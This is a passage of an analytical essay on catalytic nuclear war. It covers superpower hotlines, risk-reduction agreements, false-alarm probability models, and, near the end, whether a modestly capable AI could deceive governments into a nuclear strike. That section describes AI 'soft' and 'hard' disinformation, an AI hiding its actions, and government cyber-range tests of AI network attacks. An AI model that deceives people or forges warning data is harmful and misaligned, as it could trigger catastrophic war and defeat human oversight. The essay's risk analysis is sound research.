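During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later he announced over Moscow radio that he was withdrawing the missiles, partly because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic cable. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened that August.

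The hotline between Washington and Moscow originally used teleprinters rather than telephones. Machines at the Pentagon and in Moscow exchanged encrypted text over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language. Text was slower than speech, but it gave translators exact wording to work from and leaders a little time to think before they answered. Operators sent test messages every hour to find faults before a crisis. People repeatedly cut the cable by accident, including a Finnish farmer who was ploughing.

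The hotline's best test of the kind Schelling had in mind came on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of its crew. Some American officials at first suspected Egypt or the Soviet Union, before Israel admitted responsibility, saying it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the scene only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt.

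Without that message, Soviet officers would have seen American warplanes heading towards a Soviet ally in the middle of a war. The message was also easy to believe, because the Soviets could soon see for themselves whether the aircraft attacked Egypt. It is much harder for a government to prove its innocence of something its rival cannot observe.

### The Soviet proposal of 1970

The superpowers discussed a third-party attack directly in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, reported to President Nixon from Vienna in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970). According to a telegram quoted alongside the letter, Smith's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, asked in April for measures against accidental and unauthorized launches, and for measures to make war less likely "through provocative attack by a third party".

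The only concrete example he gave was a geographic limit on patrols by missile submarines. The limit might have helped identify an attacker, since a missile launched from waters closed to both superpowers would probably belong to a third party. It could also have kept American submarines further from Soviet shores, which Moscow wanted anyway.

Washington was wary even of technical cooperation. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), officials had the SALT delegation revise a statement in May so that it would not suggest joint systems for dealing with accidental or unauthorized launches.

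The talks did clear up one misunderstanding. Semenov had remarked in April that silos might already be empty when an enemy's warheads arrived. Smith asked whether he meant that a government should launch on signals from a fallible warning system. A Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, privately resented the question and said the Soviets had been applying training doctrine from American manuals. The Americans concluded that the Soviets might wrongly believe the United States planned to launch on warning. Smith told them it had no such plan and quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who had called the strategy very dangerous. Semenov called the clarification valuable, but the agency's history records no matching Soviet statement.

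A false warning would have frightened the Soviets more easily if they had gone on believing that the United States would launch its missiles at the first alarm. But the American delegation also thought that Soviet uncertainty might have some deterrent value, which reassuring them could reduce.

Semenov made his boldest proposal in a note he handed Smith at a concert. According to the memoirs of Smith and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, the note proposed that if either superpower learned of plans for a provocative attack, the two would act together to prevent it or, if they were too late, to punish the guilty country.

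The proposal named no country, but Americans generally read it as aimed at China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington had asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger recorded telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in July 1970 that the note seemed almost to suggest an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts. He said that technical arrangements for notifying each other of accidents posed no great problem, but that cooperation of this kind would significantly change the postwar international order. He added that a matter so politically important should be handled at a higher level than SALT.

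Dobrynin quickly backed away. He said that the Soviet delegation in Vienna had written the text, that he had worried people would read too much into it, and that Moscow would drop the clause if the Americans objected. It is therefore hard to know how seriously the Soviet leadership took the idea. They may have raised it to find out how Washington felt about China.

Nixon was already looking for an opening to Beijing, and an anti-Chinese pact would have ruined it. Britain and France, which also had nuclear weapons, would have disliked the pact too. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* records that in June Nixon wrote "very significant! China" on a report from Kissinger. He wrote this beside a statement that the Soviets would limit missile defences to stopping attacks by third countries, not beside the provocative-attack proposal.

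The proposal was also a weak defence against a catalytic war. Joint punishment would have required both governments to identify the culprit quickly and correctly, and a convincing false flag attack could have turned both superpowers against an innocent country. Moscow could have staged something like Kahn's "arranged accident" and then asked for American help against China.

Later that July, Kissinger told Dobrynin he was willing to separate problems that concerned only their two countries, such as unauthorized missile launches and mass flights of bombers, from those that affected third countries. A limited technical agreement might then be possible.

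### The agreements of 1971 and 1973

The two governments signed that technical agreement, usually called the Accidents Agreement, in September 1971. Each promised to keep improving its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of:

- an accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war
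- unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, if they could create such a risk
- signs of interference with those systems or their communications, on the same condition

They also agreed to notify each other before launching missiles beyond their own territory towards the other country, and to use the hotline for urgent messages. On the same day they agreed to add satellite links to the hotline, which made it less dependent on cables that farmers could accidentally cut.

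The duty to report interference comes closest to covering a catalytic war, because it applies to any forger who interferes with a warning system. If both sides reported interference at the same time, they would have a strong reason to suspect a third party.

The weakness is that each side decides for itself whether an incident is dangerous enough to report. A government that admits interference also tells its rival that its warning system may not detect an attack, which it would least want to reveal during a crisis. Published accounts of the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 describe no notice to Moscow while they were happening. Washington could argue that a faulty computer at home wasn't interference, but Brezhnev's angry message in 1979 shows that Washington's silence worried him. The Soviet Union was more forthcoming in October 1986, when a missile tube exploded on its submarine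 K-219 in the Atlantic. Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan within about a day.

The Soviets revived the political half of the 1970 idea in 1972, when they proposed a treaty in which the two superpowers would renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger thought the draft would wreck NATO's strategy and amount to a virtual alliance for imposing the superpowers' will on China. He spent more than a year making it harmless, with help from the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the result, the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, in June 1973.

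The fourth article of the 1973 US-Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War obliges the two governments to begin urgent consultations if relations between any countries, including themselves, appear to involve a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not provide for joint punishment, and another article preserves each side's right of self-defence and its duties to allies. The fourth article would apply to a third party's plot, but only after somebody had noticed the danger. Kissinger later called the agreement only marginally useful.

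The agreement faced its first test four months later, in the crisis over Egypt, when the United States put its forces on alert before replying to Brezhnev's letter. The agreement did little to help end the crisis.

### Centres for sharing information

In the early 1980s Senator Sam Nunn asked the Strategic Air Command how well it could identify the source of a nuclear attack by a third party, and the answer worried him. He and Senator John Warner proposed centres in Washington and Moscow where officers from both countries would work on such problems together. The Reagan administration accepted a narrower version, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the next year. These are two national offices, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet, now Russian, defence ministry, connected by a secure link.

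The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle routine messages, such as notices of missile tests and information that arms control treaties require, and leave crises to the leaders and their hotline. This is less than Senator Sam Nunn wanted, but staff who exchange messages every week know what a normal one looks like and would notice an odd one. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the link between the centers for warnings about cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the American election.

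A launch notice helps only if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995, Norway informed Moscow before launching a large scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

A joint warning centre would have put American and Russian officers in one room. The two countries tried this at the end of 1999, when officers from both sat together in Colorado in case the date change confused their computers. They saw no false attacks, but did see Russia fire short-range missiles in its war in Chechnya. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where each side would share what its warning systems detected.

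It never opened. Officials argued for years about taxes and legal liability, and by the time those disputes might have been settled, relations were much worse.

A centre where officers from both countries compared satellite data might have been the best available defence against false sensor readings. Someone who had deceived one country's satellites would have to deceive the other's as well, or the officers would notice that their data didn't match. The centre would help less if one side had really attacked, because the attacker's officers could share false data. Russian officers could not prove that Russia was innocent, but they could quickly show that a supposed launch from somewhere else hadn't appeared on their screens.

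### India's stray missile

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 120 kilometres inside the border. The flight lasted less than seven minutes. The missile carried no live warhead. It damaged property but hurt nobody.

Pakistan's air force tracked the missile. According to Bloomberg News, which cited unnamed people, the military prepared to fire back a similar missile but held off because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Pakistan's military announced the incident on 10 March and asked India to explain it. India said nothing publicly until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable. It later dismissed three air force officers.

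India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors general of military operations since the 1970s. Bloomberg reported that India didn't use it, and Pakistani officials complained that nobody had told them about the BrahMos launch. Written agreements didn't clearly require India to call. A 2005 agreement on advance notice of missile tests covers only ballistic missiles, and the BrahMos is a cruise missile. A 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents covers nuclear weapons, but India treats the BrahMos as a conventional missile.

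The case is encouraging mainly because of Pakistan's restraint. Its officers had little reason to think a war had started, since they had seen only one missile, in peacetime, and it did little damage. If it had hit a crowded building during the 2019 crisis, India's two days of silence would have looked much more alarming. Nobody in Delhi called, perhaps because it would have been embarrassing to admit that the missile was India's. A country framed by a third party would have more reason to call, because it would be innocent.

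Pakistan didn't simply accept the explanation, either. It asked for a joint investigation, and India refused.

### Present channels

As of October 2026, Washington and Moscow still have the most complete set of channels. The hotline now carries e-mail as well as older forms of text. The agreements of 1971 and 1973 have no expiry date. Regular data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, stopped when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. That month, the two countries agreed to resume high-level military talks.

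The most useful recent evidence comes from 21 November 2024, when Russia fired a new missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile could have carried nuclear warheads, and American satellites would have detected its launch. The Kremlin said it had sent an automatic notice through the risk reduction centres 30 minutes earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received a warning shortly before the launch. The channel worked even though the United States was arming Ukraine. But a Kremlin spokesman had said the day before that the two presidents' secure line wasn't in use.

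Washington and Beijing have a line between their leaders, agreed in 1998, and another between their defence ministries, which opened in 2008. American officials have had trouble getting China to answer. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Some Chinese experts compare crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage people to drive too fast, and think the hotlines make American patrols near China bolder.

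Cooperation has improved a little since then. China told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, although no agreement between them required it. In November 2025 their defence ministers agreed to set up new military channels.

The newest channel deals with AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a line for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue whose next meeting is due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The line could help in a catalytic crisis if one government discovered that an AI system, rather than the other government, was behind an intrusion. But it has no track record yet, and experience with older lines suggests that its usefulness will depend mainly on whether the other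 side is willing to answer.

The military hotline is the proven channel between India and Pakistan. In May 2025, Pakistan's director general of military operations used it to call his Indian counterpart and arrange a ceasefire. The two countries have also exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, even in years when they had just fought or nearly fought. Neither the hotline nor the lists would help much in the minutes after a missile launch.

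### What a forger could do to a channel

A third party would find an official hotline hard to imitate, because the equipment, encryption and operators at both ends are fixed and the operators test the line constantly. A third party would probably impersonate someone on an ordinary telephone instead, as the man who called President Zardari in 2008 did. The best defense against that trick is for a leader who gets a strange call to ask about it on the official line, which the caller doesn't control.

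Cutting a hotline may be easier than forging messages on it. If the line went dead as a false warning appeared, the government that received the warning could take the silence as further evidence of an attack. The 1971 agreement requires each side to report interference with communications, but a government would need another channel to send the report. Several separate lines are therefore better than one excellent line. It would also help if the two sides agreed in peacetime that a dead line does not prove hostility.

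A forger could also make real messages less believable. If people knew that a channel had once carried a fake, they would doubt the next genuine message sent through it. Even a failed forgery could have this effect if it became public.

A channel between rivals is far more useful after an unexplained explosion than while a missile is in flight. Each government has to translate the message, find the right person and agree on a reply, which could easily take longer than the missile does to arrive.

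### When neither side trusts the other

A government that expects a surprise attack also expects its rival to send reassuring messages beforehand. Schelling described an extreme case in which the Russians send an urgent message in the middle of a nuclear war, admitting guilt and offering to surrender. If the Americans believed a false offer or ignored a sincere one, the result would be disastrous. He asked what the Russians could do to prove that they meant it.

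Before a war, nuclear rivals could reassure each other by keeping their submarines in port, leaving bombers parked in the open where satellites can photograph them, or letting foreign officers walk around a base. These steps are persuasive because a country about to attack would be foolish to take them. A frightened government may refuse to take them for the same reason, since they would expose its forces to the rival it fears. A country with a secure second-strike force can take more of these risks, but the country that most needs to reassure its rival may be the least able to take them.

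People already in the other country could also help, as Schelling hoped. A military attaché can visit the other army's headquarters, notice when an officer is lying badly and report home in his own code. In April 2025, two weeks before they started fighting, India and Pakistan expelled each other's military attachés.

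## How likely catalytic war has been judged to be

Strategists have usually compared the likelihood of catalytic war with that of other ways a nuclear war could start, and have rarely estimated its probability. Most have ranked it among the least likely, as Herman Kahn did in 1960. Published probability estimates are mostly for nuclear war by mistake and only partly cover deliberate deception.

### Rowen and the sceptics

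Henry Rowen's chapter "Catalytic Nuclear War" appeared in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), a Harvard study of how to avoid nuclear war. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Rowen did not consider catalytic war very likely, because the two superpowers had a clear common interest in avoiding it.

Rowen defined catalytic war broadly, including wars that terrorists set off and wars that drew in the superpowers because they backed opposite sides in another country's dispute. Only some of these would be catalytic wars in the strict sense. This makes his judgement stronger, because the strict cases can't be more likely than the whole group.

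The common interest in avoiding war would help less during a false missile warning than after an unexplained explosion, because a government that thinks its rival has already launched also thinks the rival no longer shares that interest. Rowen was also writing about two countries with large second-strike forces, so his reasoning doesn't automatically apply to India and Pakistan.

Other contributors gave reasons to doubt particular steps. Paul Bracken of Yale thought that better technology and organization had made it almost inconceivable that a misread radar or a failed computer chip would start a war. If so, a forger would have to get past a system already good at rejecting false alarms. Richard Betts of the Brookings Institution found it hard to imagine a group of leaders calmly deciding that war was certain and that they should strike first.

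The book had much less information about the Soviet side. Stephen Meyer, who studied the Soviet military, warned that no Westerner could predict how Moscow would react to a nuclear strike, wherever it came from. The review also contrasted Bracken's confidence with *The Button*, by the journalist Daniel Ford, whose interviews led him to think that American command systems were far less reliable.

These doubts, together with the third party's apparent lack of a good motive, help explain why many people came to think the idea unworkable.

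After the attacks of September 2001, writers such as Ayson (2010) revived the idea with terrorists, rather than a government, as the instigators. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, writers such as Johnson paid more attention to hacking, disinformation and AI. These writers mostly explained how more people could provide a trigger or misdirect the blame. They offered much less new evidence on whether a government would strike, which the sceptics had doubted most.

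### Models of mistaken nuclear war

Estimates for nuclear war in general are also weak. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes them as largely based on intuition and ranging "from zero to certainty". In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 79 experts, who estimated the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world in the next ten years. Their answers ran from 0 to 100 percent, and only 18 fell in the most common range, 1 to 9 percent.

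With a model, readers can at least see how an estimate was reached. The most detailed model for this purpose is in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which estimates how often the United States or Russia might launch because of a false alarm. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the events that would have to combine to cause it.

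A fault tree calculation multiplies the likelihoods of events that must all happen and adds those of alternative routes. If false alarms of type i occur xᵢ times a year, a fraction aᵢ of them reach the president, and the president launches in a fraction bᵢ of those cases, the yearly rate of mistaken launches is the sum of xᵢ × aᵢ × bᵢ over all types.

Barrett and his co-authors took their false alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983. In those years officers held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, and either no threat assessment conferences or two. They assumed that a crisis as serious as the one over Cuba would most likely occur about once in 50 years and last between 13 and 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values, once assuming that leaders might believe an alarm at any time and once assuming that they would believe it only in a crisis.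 Their June 2013 preprint gives these results:

| | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Leaders would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly chance of a mistaken launch | 2% | 1% |
| Median yearly chance | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| False alarms of the most serious kind, ordinary causes (median per year) | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| The same, caused by nuclear terrorism (median per year) | 0.0006 | 0.0000008 |

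These figures are probably too high in some respects. The model includes the chance that a leader would launch on a convincing false alarm, but Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm that had clearly gone that far, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Yeltsin didn't launch. For events that have never happened, they started by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and then adjusted for the evidence. After n cases with no launch, the average estimate is 1 / (n + 2), or one in three after a single case. Most people would put the chance much lower, but no data can settle it. The model also leaves out many ways a war could start, which could make its total too low.

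The model includes one kind of deliberate provocation, a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. The terrorists might, for example, get control of one country's missile and fire it at the other. The model doesn't include forged sensor data or messages. Its rate of nuclear terrorism comes from the Lugar survey, whose answers Barrett and his co-authors thought were probably too high.

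It also assumed that terrorists strike at random times. The model's crises fill only about 14 hours a year on average, so a random attack would almost never happen during one. This is largely why the last figure in the table is 750 times smaller than the one beside it. A third party that waited for a crisis would remove most of that protection, although it might have to wait for decades. The researchers warned that they might have neglected the behaviour of an intelligent adversary, who could time an attack for a crisis or help to cause one, and urged both governments to study the possibility.

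Later work leaves a similar gap. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers* gives a training exercise, a weather phenomenon and a malfunction as examples of events a country might misinterpret. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every route to nuclear war and found 14. One begins with a bomb set off by a private group, for which they cite Ayson. They attribute false alarms to technical faults, human error, military exercises and harmless events, and have no separate category for forgery.

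They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but declined to estimate a probability because too much of it would be guesswork. Historians disagree about how dangerous the incidents were. A 2014 report by Patricia Lewis and others argued that many had come quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had come close.

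### Multiplying the five steps

A similar calculation works for a single attempt at catalytic war. Its chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where the five factors are the chances of a working trigger, detection, mistaken blame, a decision to strike and growth into an exchange. Each is the chance that the step happens if all the earlier ones have.

The result is very sensitive to the guesses. If each step has a 10 percent chance, P is 1 in 100,000. If each has a 50 percent chance, P is about 3 percent, more than 3,000 times higher. One reasonable person could easily put the chance of a decision to strike at 10 percent and another at 50 percent, since no nuclear-armed government has ever faced a successful forgery of an attack.

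The likelihood of each step also depends on the method. A hoax telephone call is easy to make, and Pakistani officials believed one in 2008, but it gave Pakistan little reason to launch. A nuclear explosion in a capital city would create far more pressure to strike, but almost nobody outside a government could arrange one. An estimate that assumed a method as easy as the call and as provocative as the explosion would therefore be wrong.

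The more serious mistake is to multiply the average chances of the steps as if they were independent. If the trigger works and somebody notices it, the remaining steps are blame, the decision and growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these has a 1 percent chance in normal times and a 50 percent chance in a crisis, and that a tenth of the time is spent in crisis. Each step then has an average chance of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives about 1 in 4,900.

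The correct method is to multiply the chances within each period and then average the results. The chance of all three steps is one in a million in normal times and 12.5 percent in a crisis, for an average of about 1 in 80. That is 60 times the first answer, and a third party that waited for a crisis would have a 12.5 percent chance.

A crisis raises the chances together because the same suspicion affects all of them. Leaders who already expect an attack are quicker to blame their rival and have less reason to wait, and the rival is more likely to have forces ready to fire back. Barrett and his colleagues describe a mechanism from Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and critic of American nuclear procedures. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two of them were enough for a high-confidence warning.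 In a crisis, the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one false sensor report could trigger that warning. NORAD also worried about sabotage and might have counted an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack.

Some features of a crisis hinder the third party. Leaders may check more carefully because the stakes are higher, and senior officials are already awake and talking to each other, as Rice and Indian officials were in 2008.

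A related problem is that adding up the risks from several routes to war can give a total that is too low or too high. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how smaller wars might draw great powers into fighting each other. One of their models multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers get involved, that the war escalates and that nobody calms it down. They note that treating their routes as independent understates the total if the routes reinforce one another. But if several routes have a common cause, such as the spread of AI, adding them up can count the same danger more than once.

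### What 77 years without a case can show

No catalytic war has happened since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation called the rule of three. If an event has a constant yearly chance r, the chance of n years without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3 / n

With 77 years, r is about 3.9 percent. If the true rate were higher, 77 quiet years would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Barrett and his co-authors used the same reasoning for mistaken launches and got an upper limit of 8 percent from 37 years of similar warning systems. They commented that many readers would find even that too high to be a useful check.

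This rules out very little, because almost nobody believes the yearly rate is as high as 4 percent, which would mean about a one in three chance of a war in any decade. The record also does little to distinguish between the rates that people do believe. The chance of 77 years without such a war would be 46 percent at a rate of 1 percent a year and 93 percent at 0.1 percent, so the record favours the lower rate by only about two to one.

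The true rate has also probably changed over time, because the number of nuclear states, the quality of warning systems and relations between rivals have all changed. A long safe period in the past is therefore weaker evidence about the risk today.

A more basic problem is that, if serious attempts are rare, 77 years without a catalytic war reveal little about the chance that an attempt would succeed. The yearly rate of catalytic war is the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by that chance. If there were one serious attempt a century, a 3 percent chance of success would lead to a catalytic war about once in 3,300 years, and a 1 in 100,000 chance would lead to one about every 10 million years. In both cases, one would expect 77 years to pass without such a war.

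To learn about P, one would need to count attempts rather than years. If k attempts have all failed, the upper limit on P with 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The upper 95 percent confidence limit on an attempt's chance of success is 95 percent after one failure and 45 percent after five. Historians reject the K-129 story, and the man who called President Zardari may have wanted only to move Pakistani troops, so there has been at most one known attempt to start a nuclear war. The record therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a competent attempt would succeed.

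Some attempts may have gone unrecognized, because a failed forgery could look like an ordinary fault or a prank. If 30 competent plots had failed in secret, the limit on P would fall to about 10 percent. But nuclear rivals have been through many crises that a third party could have exploited, and the lack of good evidence that any government tried is useful evidence about motive.

False alarms provide another indirect test, because in some of them officers saw signs of an attack that wasn't happening, as they would if a third party had faked one. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Neither this nor the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995 led to a launch. This is reassuring, but in none of these cases had anyone deliberately tried to make different sensors show the same false attack.

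Kempkey and colleagues think the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because they managed a constant danger successfully, though sometimes only barely, and not because the risk was low. This may be right, but the absence of war is equally consistent with a danger that was never very large. Scott Sagan and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz had the same disagreement. Waltz thought deterrence made the probability of nuclear war almost zero, while Sagan pointed to accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation.

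### The view that wars rarely start by mistake

Many scholars think that leaders hardly ever stumble into wars. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no war is accidental, although governments often fail to foresee how long or bloody a war will be. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), a *Foreign Affairs* article excerpted on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS, argues more mildly that truly inadvertent wars are rare because leaders decide how to respond to each provocation and often look for a way out.

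Its main historical example is from the Cuban missile crisis, when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and the United States did not retaliate. Two more are from 2024. In January an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers in a drone attack, and in April Iran fired many drones and missiles at Israel. Neither attack led to a full-scale war at the time. Israel and Iran did go to war in June 2025, but only after Israel had decided to attack.

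This is good evidence against catalytic war, because these governments had suffered real attacks and blamed the right side, but still held back. A third party would need a government to respond to a false provocation much more violently than governments usually respond to real ones. But none of these leaders thought that hundreds of nuclear warheads would land within half an hour, so the cases are a better guide to how a government would react to a disguised bombing or a forged threat than to a false missile warning.

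Nuclear weapons probably also make leaders more careful, partly because they fear that a crisis might get out of control. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews four books by writers who doubt that nuclear weapons have transformed international politics as much as many theorists claimed. Even these sceptics concede that nuclear war and major conventional war between nuclear states are unlikely.

*Politically Unthinkable* (2024) asks why strategists' scenarios so often include nuclear use when it has never happened in the dozens of wars and crises involving nuclear states. It argues that the scenarios usually rely on comparisons of nuclear forces and leave out the political obstacles to using them. Schelling made a similar complaint about novels in 1960. Both criticisms apply to much of the writing on catalytic war, where invented leaders often go from suspicion to a nuclear strike within a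 few sentences.

Herman Kahn (1984), in *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, thought that both superpowers were prudent and that either would start a nuclear war only out of desperation. He guessed that somebody would use nuclear weapons within the next hundred years, but probably on a small scale. His view of the superpowers is less reassuring about a forged attack than about wars of ambition, because a forger aims to make a prudent government desperate.

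Schwartz and Derber (1989), in *The Nuclear Seduction*, also thought the danger came from leaders' choices, but they were much gloomier. They argued that American and Soviet leaders knowingly risked nuclear war several times during conflicts in poorer countries. If they are right, governments regularly create the crises in which a third party would have its best chance. Barrett's model can't account for this because it treats crises as events that simply happen at a certain rate.

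Catalytic war is also compatible with the claim that wars are deliberate, because a deceived leader would still be choosing to strike. Leaders have used force based on false evidence before. In August 1964 President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam after reports of a second attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, an attack that almost certainly never happened.

One man's deliberate deception also contributed to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German officials that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, used the story at the United Nations to make the case for war. The defector admitted in 2011 that he had invented it and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. But the American government already leaned towards war and had months to check the story.

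Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq could retaliate against American cities, so attacking either by mistake would harm the United States far less than attacking a nuclear power by mistake. The c in the earlier threshold was therefore small, and a government could act on evidence too weak to justify attacking Russia or China.

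## Whether a modestly capable AI could be the third party

An AI wouldn't need to be far more intelligent than any person to start a catalytic war, though many accounts of AI catastrophe assume such a system. Nine countries already own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, along with missiles to carry them and plans for their use, so a third party only has to deceive someone who can order a launch. A modestly capable AI might be able to do that. The term means a system that can do skilled remote work, such as hacking, writing and impersonation, about as well as a competent human team, but has no military forces and no decisive superiority over people.

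Nobody has reported an AI system trying to start a nuclear war. The evidence comes from tests of the separate skills this would take and from incidents in which AI systems went well beyond what their testers intended.

### The argument and its sources

Johnson treats AI mainly as a tool for human plotters. In his 2021 Modern War Institute article, he accepted that interfering with warning satellites and radars was probably beyond opportunistic or unsophisticated groups, but he expected AI to make it easier. At the time, no AI system had shown that it could plan and carry out a long attack on a network by itself.

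*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) considered AI as the instigator. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND report examined three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately build AI into its nuclear decisions, an advanced AI might take control of those decisions without permission while safeguards were weak, or an AI might deceive people into using the weapons. Only the third resembles a catalytic war. RAND divided the deception into "soft" disinformation, such as messages that convince leaders a strike is necessary, and "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data.

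The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, said in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead. He listed four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people.

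That finding doesn't rule out an AI starting a nuclear war, which Vermeer said would be "cataclysmic". Starting a war is also easier than causing extinction. The third party doesn't need to control missiles, because the government it deceives already does. An AI that didn't try to preserve itself also wouldn't need to outlast its human operators. Any AI would still need a goal that a nuclear war served, and the ability to deceive people without getting caught.

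Other writers expect trouble from ordinary AI in an unstable world. "Catastrophe through Chaos", a 2025 essay by Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes a disaster with no single clear cause, in which rapid AI progress makes the world so tense that almost any incident could trigger a catastrophe. A catalytic war would be one version of this, but the essay is a scenario and offers no evidence about how governments would respond to a forgery.

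The case against an AI third party often rests on leaders' reluctance to share power. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", so an elected leader who proposed trusting it with nuclear war could expect to lose office quickly. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up control of nuclear decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI will soon have launch authority, but a catalytic war doesn't require that, because a human leader gives a genuine order. NTI (2025) raised the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, and Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

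### Setting off the trigger

A real nuclear explosion is the hardest trigger for an AI to arrange. The AI would need a weapon, or the material for one, and people to move it. It could try to hire or trick those people, but any of them might reveal the plan. Aum Shinrikyo's main problem was a lack of nuclear material, which better advice from an AI wouldn't have solved.

Faking warning data takes only access to the right computers and the skill to use it. The best public measurements of AI hacking come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In its range "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model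 became the first to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

Results have improved quickly since then:

| Published | Simulated network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
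| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, focused on industrial systems | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a hardened network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every run it finished |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

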